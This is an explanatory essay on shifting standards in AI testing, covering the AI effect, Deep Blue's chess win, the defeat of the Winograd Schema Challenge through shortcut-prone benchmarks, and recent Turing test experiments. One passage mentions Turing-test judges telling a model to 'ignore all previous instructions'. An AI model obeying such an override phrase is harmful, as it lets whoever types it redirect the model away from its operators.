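# Moving the goalposts in AI testing: chess, the Winograd Schema Challenge and the Turing test

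## The AI effect and the case of chess

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), moving the goalposts means changing the standard for success after a machine has met it, without a good independent reason. The accusation tends to arise when a machine passes a test that people had thought required intelligence, and some observers respond that the test never measured intelligence. This happened with chess in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It happened again in 2019 with the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and in 2025 with a three-party version of the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine at once and must say which is the person.

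The accusation builds on an older complaint about what AI researchers call the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) relayed a recent version of the complaint by the writer Deni Ellis Béchard, who argued that someone from 1995 might consider today's systems superhuman.

### Where the complaint comes from

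The mathematician Alan Turing described something close to the AI effect in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that whether we regard an object as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the object itself. One man might see intelligence in it while another saw none because he "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". Proudfoot points out in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that Turing described an experiment immediately afterwards. A weak chess player in one room plays an opponent in another, who is either a second weak player or a man working through a chess program with pencil and paper. Turing said he had tried something like it, and that the player might find it quite hard to tell which opponent he faced.

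Turing returned to the idea in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952. He said that if people can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, they regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking. He was talking about brains, though writers often quote the remark as a comment on machines.

Neither passage quite describes the AI effect, which concerns the same public before and after a machine succeeds. Turing compared two observers, one who knows the rules and one who does not. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, connects this comparison to the AI effect by reading the 1948 passage as a sign that Turing expected experts to explain away intelligence in machines. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, reads the passage as a theory of the concept of intelligence, in which intelligence, like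 colour or beauty, depends partly on how a thing strikes suitable observers. If Proudfoot is right, Turing was not accusing the better-informed observer of any mistake.

The slogans came later, and their wording has changed over time. The best known belongs to John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named AI: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." Semafor dates the line to the 1970s but cites no document for it, so it is safer to treat it as a remembered saying. Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked at Xerox and Apple, usually gets credit for "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which is how Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Tesler later corrected the quotation, explaining that he had said, around 1970, that *intelligence* is whatever machines haven't done yet.

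The correction matters because the popular wording concerns the name of a research field, and a field can drop its solved problems for mundane reasons. In her history *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which other disciplines absorb the programs that work and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. She also described critics who responded to each success by denying that it was thinking, which is Tesler's subject. The roboticist Rodney Brooks came closest to Turing's remark when he told *Wired* in 2002 that once people understand a piece of intelligence, it loses its magic and they call it just a computation.

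### Three claims under one name

The phrase "AI effect" combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that people lower their estimate of a task after a machine does it. The second is that they do this to protect human uniqueness. The third is that lowering the estimate is unjustified. Anyone who accuses a critic of moving the goalposts is asserting the third claim, but very often the only evidence offered is that the critic's estimate fell.

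But an estimate can fall for good reason. Someone might believe that only a generally intelligent system could do a certain task, until a system without general intelligence does it. That shows the belief was false, so it is sensible to stop treating the task as a sign of general intelligence. In that case, the description is true of that person, but the verdict is false. Someone who badly wants humans to be special may still have a sound argument, so motive does not settle the matter either.

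Turing distinguished his point about understanding a thing's rules from people's unwillingness to admit that "mankind can have any rivals in intellectual power". Proudfoot shows that Turing listed this unwillingness among the purely emotional objections to machine intelligence, which he thought it pointless to refute.

Experimental evidence on the motive comes mainly from Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who published five studies with 5,111 participants in 2023. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), the two Stanford researchers had noticed that people discussing AlphaGo, a program that was beating the best players of the board game Go, grew defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do. They listed twenty human attributes. AI shares ten of these, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a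 personality, being moral and having relationships. A survey of 200 people supported this division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty attributes, but the gap was small for the shared ones and large for the distinctive ones.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI gave distinctively human attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin then tested whether the result came from thinking of a non-human thing in human terms, or from participants guessing what the experimenters wanted. In the last study, just mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the result.

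Santoro and Monin named this result "the AI effect", but it differs from the effect Tesler described. They had expected readers to also downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, such as logic and language, and readers did not. They confirm this in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) and add that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Participants were also judging what is essential to being human, not what counts as a sign of intelligence, and nobody asked them about a test that a machine had just passed. The studies therefore lend some support to the idea that news of AI leads people to stress what still sets them apart, but none to the idea that people demote whatever machines have learned to do. Neither Simmons nor the SPSP summary gives effect sizes, and in samples this large even a slight shift can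 be statistically significant.

No direct replication seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone published the closest later experiment in 2024, and its results were partly the opposite. After reading a language model's answers, participants rated the capacities to act and to feel as *less* uniquely human than before.

### Chess as a proxy test

Whether a lowered estimate is justified depends on what the test could show in the first place. A proxy test measures performance on one task, which people take as evidence of a broader ability. It is valid to the degree that it measures the ability its users say it measures. Reading letters off an eye chart is a valid test of eyesight until somebody memorises the chart, after which their correct answers are no longer evidence that they can see well. Validity therefore depends on who is taking the test and how they arrive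 at their answers, so a test can work well for people and badly for machines. A human grandmaster can also hold conversations and plan journeys, but a machine that plays chess equally well may have no other abilities.

Prominent researchers treated chess as a proxy for intelligence. Turing used it as his main example of machine intelligence from 1946. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, though it took forty. In 1958 Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have got to the heart of human intellectual activity.

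Doubts about chess are nearly as old. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) reconstructs a seminar on minds and machines at Manchester University in October 1949, where Turing argued with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi held that a machine can perform any art to the extent that the art's rules can be specified, and he dismissed chess because its rules can be. Gonçalves quotes this view from Polanyi's later book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), so the 1949 date rests on Gonçalves's reconstruction. On either date it is an advance objection, one recorded before any system had passed the test. Gonçalves thinks it helped push Turing from chess to conversation in his 1950 paper. If so, Turing gave up chess as the main test to meet his critics, decades before a machine could win at it.

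Polanyi's objection has a weakness, though. The rules of chess are easy to specify, but they determine only which moves are legal, not which are good. It took half a century to specify how to play well.

McCarthy also objected in advance, but on different grounds. In a draft paper, McCarthy (1989) noted that Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, had beaten its first grandmaster, but with millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster used. He complained that chess programming had taken on the character of a sport and a business, and that programmers had rarely pursued scientific aims.

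### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue chose its moves by search. Starting from the position on the board, it generated its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on, building a tree of continuations. At the end of each line of play, a formula scored the final position on features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The program then worked back up the tree, assuming that each side would choose the move that was best for itself. It gave each earlier position the highest value among the positions one move further on if the machine was to move, and the lowest if the opponent was. It then played the move that led to the highest value.

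The number of positions a chess program must examine grows exponentially with how far it looks ahead. A position offers about 40 moves, so looking d moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining about 40^d positions, or some 2.6 million for four moves and 4 billion for six. Tech Monitor, reporting from the match's fact sheet, gave Deep Blue 32 processors, 512 dedicated chess chips and a speed of 200 million moves a second, against an estimated two for Kasparov. At that rate, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, enough to search every line six moves deep but not seven. Alpha-beta search can at best nearly double that depth. It abandons a line once one of the players clearly has a better option elsewhere, without changing the final choice. Deep Blue also followed forcing sequences further than quiet ones, and its team supplied a library of openings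 that grandmasters had helped to prepare. The chess chips and the scoring formula could be used only for chess.

### What observers made of the win

The 1997 match was the third between Kasparov and the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat recall in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that he had easily beaten Deep Thought in 1989. He won again in Philadelphia in February 1996, despite losing the opening game.

That single lost game was enough to change Hofstadter's mind about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had predicted that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it. He thought a program that strong would have general intelligence and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. After the 1996 match he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. He compared a machine playing chess without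 deep thinking to flying without flapping one's wings.

Hofstadter's change of mind follows from the evidence, although it looks like a textbook case of the AI effect, especially since he had printed Tesler's remark in the same book as his prediction. He had held that a machine that played at that level would also be generally intelligent. Deep Blue was close to that level but could not discuss poetry or anything else. He could have saved the prediction only by calling Deep Blue generally intelligent, which nobody believed. He did lose some authority to say which other tasks require thought, because his firm intuition about chess had been wrong.

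Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had also been wrong when he told his students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. But in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) rejected the view that the machine showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the operations of single neurons would look just as blind. Grandmasters cannot settle the question by reporting that they do not search millions of positions, because people are unaware of most of what their brains do. A grandmaster might be comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions and experience only the right one "occurring" to him. McDermott wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because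 it does not flap its wings.

Hofstadter and McDermott used the same comparison with flight to support opposite conclusions. Hofstadter compared playing chess to flying and thinking to flapping wings, which is only one way to fly. McDermott compared thinking itself to flying, so a machine may think by its own means. No further fact about Deep Blue could settle their disagreement, because it is about whether "thinking" means a result or a way of reaching it.

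They were closer on breadth. McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to be really intelligent, since it could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He called it a "little bit" intelligent. Narrowness is a better objection than blindness, which would also disqualify brains. It could also have been raised before the match, because everyone already knew that the machine could only play chess. The match showed that such a narrow machine could beat the champion, which people had not known.

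John McCarthy's response to Deep Blue's win complicates its use as the standard example of the AI effect. In *AI as Sport*, a review published in *Science* a month after the match, McCarthy (1997) discounted the win. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI in 1965, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. McCarthy replied that the field had behaved like geneticists who bred flies for racing. Such work would produce some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He was objecting to how the field had pursued chess, not complaining that people refused to call a working program AI. He had drafted this objection in 1989, so he cannot have made it up to explain away Deep Blue's win.

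McCarthy also identified what chess programs were missing. Human players consider only a few promising moves, and early programs did the same until about 1969, when programmers found that examining every move worked better. He later learned that Deep Blue did skip some moves deep in the tree. Programmers had also abandoned a method used by an early Soviet program, which could reject a move because it resembled one that had failed in a parallel position. People also divide a board into regions, analyse each somewhat separately and then consider how they interact, which chess programs had never done. McCarthy proposed showing the difference on a board 8 squares by 32, where he expected people to play almost as well as on the normal one, while programs like those of 1997 would be unable to search deeply.

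Gonçalves answers that heavy computation need not count against a machine, and cites a letter of about 1951 in which Turing called the difference between machine and brain "largely a quantitative matter". This answers the complaint about the amount of computing better than the one about the missing methods. McCarthy had made a prediction about those methods. He wrote that Go allows up to 361 moves in a position, so even a computer must pick out the promising ones, and that it must also divide the board into parts. AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, did use a neural network to find promising moves and concentrated on them, but its designers gave it no procedure for dividing the board.

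## The Winograd Schema Challenge and its authors' verdict

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge. Unlike chess, it tests something that nearly everyone can do. One of its sentences is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the test-taker must say what is too large. People choose the trophy, usually without noticing that "it" could refer to either object. If "small" replaces "large", they choose the suitcase.

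A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. Levesque named the schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains a pair about city councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because they "feared" or "advocated" violence. Grammar does not determine who "they" are. People seem to work this out by commonsense reasoning, which draws on everyday knowledge of objects and other people, and Levesque proposed the schemas as a proxy test for that ability.

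### Why the test looked hard to cheat

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) sets out the conditions for the test sentences. Each sentence mentions two parties of the same kind, such as two men or two objects, and a pronoun that could refer to either. Changing one special word must change which party the pronoun refers to, and an untrained reader must find both answers obvious. The paper also rules out pairs that a program could answer from word associations. For example, women might stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", but only the women can be pregnant, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. A racecar that zooms by a school bus because it is going so "fast" is nearly as bad, since ordinary writing often links racecars with speed. Levesque and colleagues replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

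The examiner uses only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun would choose "suitcase" in either sentence of the trophy pair, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large". It therefore has a 50% chance of being right, as does any other rule that ignores the special word. Levesque and colleagues concluded that tricks with word order or vocabulary "will not work", and that access to a large body of English text would probably not help much.

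"The Winograd Schema Challenge" presented its test as an improvement on Turing's, which it faulted for depending on deception. To pass for human, a machine must invent personal details, such as its height and who its parents are. Free conversation also lets a program dodge questions with jokes and canned small talk, as the winners of the Loebner competition, a restricted version of Turing's test, did. Judges can also disagree about the same transcript, whereas a schema question has one right answer, which a computer can mark.

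Captchas, the distorted digits that websites ask visitors to read, are just as easy to mark. Levesque and colleagues rejected them as a test of thinking because a program trained on an enormous collection of digits might match people at a task too limited to support a general conclusion. They thought schemas were safer because the sentences could be about anything, but critics later made much the same argument against schemas.

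### From 58% to 90%

The only competition took place in 2016. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) describes two planned rounds. The first used 60 pronoun problems, mostly from published books, that lacked the twin sentence of a real schema. The second would have used real schemas. To win the $25,000 prize, a system had to score at least 90% in both rounds and come within 5% of human performance. The best of the six entries scored 48% on the day, or 58% after the organisers corrected faulty punctuation in the input files. Nobody qualified for the second round, so the organisers never held it. People had little trouble with a larger pool of problems. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 91% of the answers from 21 volunteers matched the intended ones.

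The 58% is therefore not a score on Winograd schemas. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) reports that the winning team's method got 52.8% on the 273 schema sentences that later became the standard set.

Large gains came from pretrained language models, programs that have learned to predict words from large amounts of general text. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and had their models judge which sentence was more probable, the one in which the trophy is too large or the one in which the suitcase is. This method scored 63.7%. In May 2019 Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues reported a score of 72.5% in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They took BERT, a Google model that had learned to fill in hidden words, and fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular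 task) on Wikipedia passages with a repeated noun hidden and on a collection of similar pronoun problems.

By November, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) had reported a score of 90.1%, achieved by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on about 40,000 new problems. When both models were fine-tuned on the same older collection of pronoun problems, BERT scored 72.2% and RoBERTa 83.1%, so better pretraining added about 11 points. Fine-tuning on the larger new set added another 7.

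Whether 90.1% counts as human level depends on which study's human score it is compared with. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that people scored 96.5% on the same sentences, while an earlier study by David Bender found 92.1%. Under the competition's rule, the model would have failed against the higher figure and passed against the lower one.

### The designers' verdict

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped to design the test, later assessed it in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022; published in a journal in 2023). Their co-authors included Vid Kocijan and Thomas Lukasiewicz, who had helped to build the 72.5% system, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. Levesque was not a co-author. The group judged the test against three aims and found it easy for people and easy to score, but not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning.

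They drew four lessons. One is to be cautious with proxy tests, because people who propose them rarely give a solid argument connecting the task to the larger ability. Another is that a machine does not have to do a task the way people do. In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern had written that using what we know was "the only explanation that makes sense of our ability" to resolve such pronouns. That may well be true of people, but a machine does not necessarily need the same knowledge.

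The remaining lessons are about designing tests. A test set should cover as much of the target ability as possible, and the schemas hardly touched on knowledge of crafts or farming, or on what one person believes about another's beliefs. Davis had written most of them himself, at about three an hour, and often found that he couldn't write a natural-sounding second sentence to pair with a promising first one. Tests that are easy to score also tend to be less conclusive. The designers could have required systems to explain their answers, but they saw no clear way to score explanations.

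Davis and Morgenstern lowered their estimate of the test after machines had passed it. They first did so in print in April 2020, about five months after the 90.1% result, in the review they wrote with the same co-authors. There Kocijan and colleagues admitted that the claim that tricks "will not work" had proved false. They also denied that the successful systems had common sense, on the grounds that nobody had shown that they could reliably answer simple questions about stories or everyday situations. This resembles Hofstadter's reasoning about Deep Blue.

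Sakaguchi and colleagues raised doubts before the challenge's designers did. In the paper that announced the 90.1% result, they warned that the score might overestimate the common sense of machines.

### Warnings from before the pass

Several people had objected years earlier. On 5 February 2011, Hofstadter emailed Davis to predict that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without solving the problem of understanding. He thought pronouns were one type of example among thousands, and that a prize would attract engineers to the narrow puzzle rather than the general one. In April 2011 Ed Hovy, a researcher in language processing, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the 72.5% system.

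At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the challenge's designers whether success on it would be enough to convince them that a system was intelligent. At a workshop in 2015, Dan Weld argued that researchers would find ways to game any narrow test without making real progress. Kocijan and colleagues report these warnings and concede that the critics were right.

These objections were made before AI systems passed the challenge, but some are better documented than others. Hofstadter's survives in a dated email that Kocijan and colleagues quote at length. The challenge's designers wrote down the others from memory after the pass, but they had little reason to invent criticism of their own work.

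Hofstadter predicted the outcome better than the method. He expected clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence. But BERT and RoBERTa had learned from general text by filling in missing words, and researchers used them for many other language tasks. Their fine-tuning on thousands of pronoun problems fits his prediction better.

### How flawed were the sentences?

A narrower complaint is that some of the test's sentences broke its own rules. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, first posted a year before the 90.1% result, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) found that 37 of the 273 sentences (13.6%) could be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often speak of repairing roofs but seldom of repairing trees. Trinh and Le's best system got 83.8% of these 37 sentences right, but only 60.6% of the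 others.

Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the names in 131 sentences where this made sense, so that Emma failing to pass the ball to Janie became Janie failing to pass it to Emma. The right answer swaps too, so a reader who understands the sentence should do equally well on both versions. The accuracy of Trinh and Le's system fell from 63.4% on the original sentences to 53.4% on the swapped ones, close to chance.

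This is good evidence about the systems of 2018, but the 37 sentences cannot explain the later pass. When Elazar, Zhang and colleagues retrained the RoBERTa model that Sakaguchi and colleagues had used, in *Back to Square One* (2021), it scored 89.7% on the full set and 89.5% without those 37 sentences.

Elazar and colleagues offered three other explanations for the high scores: lax scoring, subtler clues left in the sentences, and knowledge that models picked up from large training sets. They made the scoring stricter by giving a point only when a model answered both sentences of a pair correctly. This lowers the chance of scoring by guessing from 1 in 2 for a single sentence to 1 in 4 for a pair. The nearest-noun rule never scores, because it gets exactly one sentence right in every pair.

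| Method | Single sentences correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Always choosing the nearest noun | 50% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, whole sentences | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, both nouns deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |

Scoring in pairs lowers everyone's score, so RoBERTa's drop from 89.7% to 79.4% doesn't show that the model used shortcuts. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 89.7% of the time would get about 80% of pairs right, almost exactly RoBERTa's result. People, who are right 96.5% of the time, would get about 93% of pairs right, so the stricter scoring also widens the gap between the model and people.

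The last two rows are better evidence of shortcuts. Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and the model still beat chance. They expected people to fail on such fragments, but that may be too strong, since a reader offered "trophy" and "suitcase" as answers could make an informed guess. Still, 40% of pairs is far below 79%, so leftover clues explain only part of the score.

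Elazar and colleagues' explanation about training is that a model can learn the facts it needs from the training problems. For example, one WinoGrande training problem involves a steel property that is harder than a wooden one. A model that learns from it that steel is hard can use that fact on an original schema about a steel ball that crashes through a table. There are far too many such facts to teach one by one, so they argued that fine-tuning should teach only the task's format, and that a fair test would leave out fine-tuning. They therefore replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the special word, and had models without fine-tuning choose between, say, "large" and "small".

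Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models performed at random, but this holds only for the newer WinoGrande problems, where the best model, ALBERT, got 20.8% of pairs right. On the original schemas it got 57.6%, and 54.8% without the 37 associative sentences. Elazar and colleagues put less weight on these scores because the original set contained more clues. Even so, the models had evidently learned something useful before any practice on pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues rely on this study in their verdict, but acknowledge that it does not cover later successes by models trained without labelled answers.

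### WinoGrande and later models

Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande, a new test meant to measure the same broad ability better. They paid online workers to write schemas, then repeatedly removed problems that simple classifiers could usually answer from RoBERTa's internal representation of the text. On the remaining problems, people scored 94.0% and the best model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, scored 79.1%. Part of that gap comes from the filtering, which discarded problems that were easy for RoBERTa. The larger scale also lowered the quality of the schemas. Kocijan and colleagues complain that many of the new sentences fall well short of Levesque's conditions.

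GPT-4 later scored 87.5% on WinoGrande. To test whether such scores depend on wording, *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) rephrased the problems so that the missing noun came at the end. It did the same with 100 of the original schema sentences. All ten models tested on these did worse on the reworded versions, and Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, fell from 88% to 66%. Memorisation may explain part of the fall, since one public collection of training text contains 58% of the original sentences. It is less likely to explain why the same model fell from 79% to 70% on 100 WinoGrande problems whose answers had never been public.

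But the rewording also changed the scoring. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words after each noun. For the reworded ones, they compared the probabilities of the nouns themselves, and a model may assign one noun a higher probability simply because it is more common. This change could account for some of the drop, as Gevers and colleagues suggest, though they consider the new measure better.

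*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) applied the deletion method to more recent models, using MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With every noun removed, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%, after a correction for each model's preference for certain answers. On ANLI, a harder test written to fool models, both kept only about a quarter. High scores on reasoning tests can therefore still depend partly on clues that remain after the nouns are removed. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested common sense more directly and found that language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones.

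Nobody seems to have published results for the leading models of 2026 on reworded Winograd schemas. Kocijan and colleagues made the broader claim that common sense remained one of the major unsolved problems of AI, but they were describing the systems of 2022, and the claim would need new evidence to support it today. Later progress has less bearing on their verdict on the test, because even if current models have plenty of common sense, that would not show that a 2019 model needed any to choose between two nouns.

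## What passing the Turing test showed

Levesque proposed his schemas as an alternative to the Turing test, which no machine had convincingly passed at the time. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) introduced the test through a parlour game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer a judge's typed questions. The man tries to make the judge take him for the woman, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In most later versions, the judge questions a person and a machine and has to say which is human.

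Turing thought that typed questions could cover almost any human activity without penalising a machine for how it looks or sounds. In his imagined exchange, the questioner asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The respondent declines to write the sonnet, then spends about 30 seconds on the sum and gets it wrong by 100.

Turing did not specify who should judge, how long the questioning should last or what score would count as a pass. The figures that people often quote as his rules come from his forecast that in about fifty years an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, this forecast is separate from the test, whose length and pass mark are adjustable. So a critic can ask for an hour of questioning, or an experimenter can settle for five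 minutes, without breaking a rule that Turing set.

### Earlier claims of a pass

The University of Reading announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a program called Eugene Goostman was the first to pass the Turing test. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human. *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (Physics Today, 2014) gives the pass mark as 30%, which matches Turing's forecast.

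The format was demanding enough. According to one judge's account in Communications of the ACM, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program side by side on the screen, then decided which was the person. A judge who could not tell the two apart should pick the program half the time, but these judges picked the person twice as often as they picked Goostman. The program therefore did what Turing had forecast, 14 years late and in only 30 games, but it did not show that people could not tell it from a human. Earlier small trials had produced similar results, including one in 1991 in which a program called PC Therapist fooled half its judges.

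GPT-4 had a stronger claim. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, first posted in 2024, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used a two-party test, in which each judge talks for five minutes to one witness, either a person or a program. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, but they called real people human more often. A judge in a two-party test can also call every witness human, which inflates every program's score. In a three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human and can compare them directly. Judges had identified older language models more than 90% of the time in earlier three-party tests.

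### The three-party experiments

In March 2025, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen posted *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, which reported the first three-party experiments in which judges could not reliably pick out the person. They added a longer experiment when they published the work in *PNAS* in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. Judges chatted with a human witness and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human and explained why. The results cover 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes. Jones and Bergen preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses beforehand, so they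 could not adjust the pass mark to suit the scores.

The machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out key words such as "father" and gives stock replies. The language models received a basic prompt explaining that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. The prompt also included recent news and the instructions given to the human players. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt, with instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

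| Machine witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, online workers | Win rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Judges who could not tell the machine from the person would pick the machine half the time, so 50% is the natural pass mark. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt scored significantly above that in both groups. Judges picked it over the real person in 185 of 254 games.

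A 50% pass mark has a drawback that Hayes and Ford pointed out in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). A machine passes when judges detect no difference between it and a human, which can also happen because the judges aren't trying. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Judges who were guessing would have picked ELIZA as the human in about half its games, but these judges did so in only 23%. They were therefore attentive enough to catch a crude program, though they might not have caught a subtler one. GPT-4.5's result depends less on this check, because guessing would not produce a win rate of 73%. LLaMa's result is weaker, because its 45% win rate over 108 games with undergraduates is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

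### Short chats and ordinary judges

Critics objected to short conversations long before language models existed. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), noted that ELIZA was good at fooling people in short conversations, but that people who set out to explore its abilities were rarely fooled for long. Jones and Bergen responded to this concern with a third preregistered experiment, in which 205 online workers played 396 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games (89 of 150) and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

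Both language models passed again, although GPT-5's lead over real people was only borderline significant. Extra time may still help judges a little. LLaMa, the only language model in both sets of experiments, won 65% of its five-minute games with online workers and 56% of its longer games. That drop could be due to chance, but judges in the five-minute experiments also did better against LLaMa when their games ran longer. Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests should last an hour or more.

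Critics also objected to the use of ordinary judges before any machine had passed the test. Hayes and Ford complained that Turing set no conditions for the judge, although the result depends on how clever and knowledgeable the judge is. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) argued that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as people do. He recommended "subcognitive" questions, which probe the associations between concepts that people build up over a lifetime.

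In defence of the experiments, Turing's forecast was about average judges, and Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them. But Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts or give judges feedback that might have helped them improve. The few judges who typed nonsense or tried tricks, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate, though they may simply have been more skilful. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, perhaps because models learn from so much writing about such experiences. That counts somewhat against French's argument, although he had subtler questions in mind.

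In 2002, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules for a much longer test. A committee chooses three judges and three people to compete with the computer. Each judge interviews all four candidates for two hours each, or 24 hours in total across the three judges. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two of the three people.

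The bet still appears to be open. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question about the outcome on the forecasting site Metaculus, stays open until the end of 2029, and forecasters have put the chance of a pass at 85%. A pass would win Kurzweil the bet, but he has not accepted every claimed success. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), which gives the stake as $20,000, he was unimpressed by Goostman and expected a long period of dubious claims.

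### The persona prompt

Hayes and Ford had warned that passing the test would require "an artificial con artist", and critics of Goostman complained in 2014 that its persona excused odd replies. The objection to GPT-4.5 is more specific and arose from the results. The model passed in both groups with the persona prompt, but without it undergraduates could usually pick out the person. Jones and Bergen had also chosen the prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. The success could therefore be credited to the people who worked out what judges would find human.

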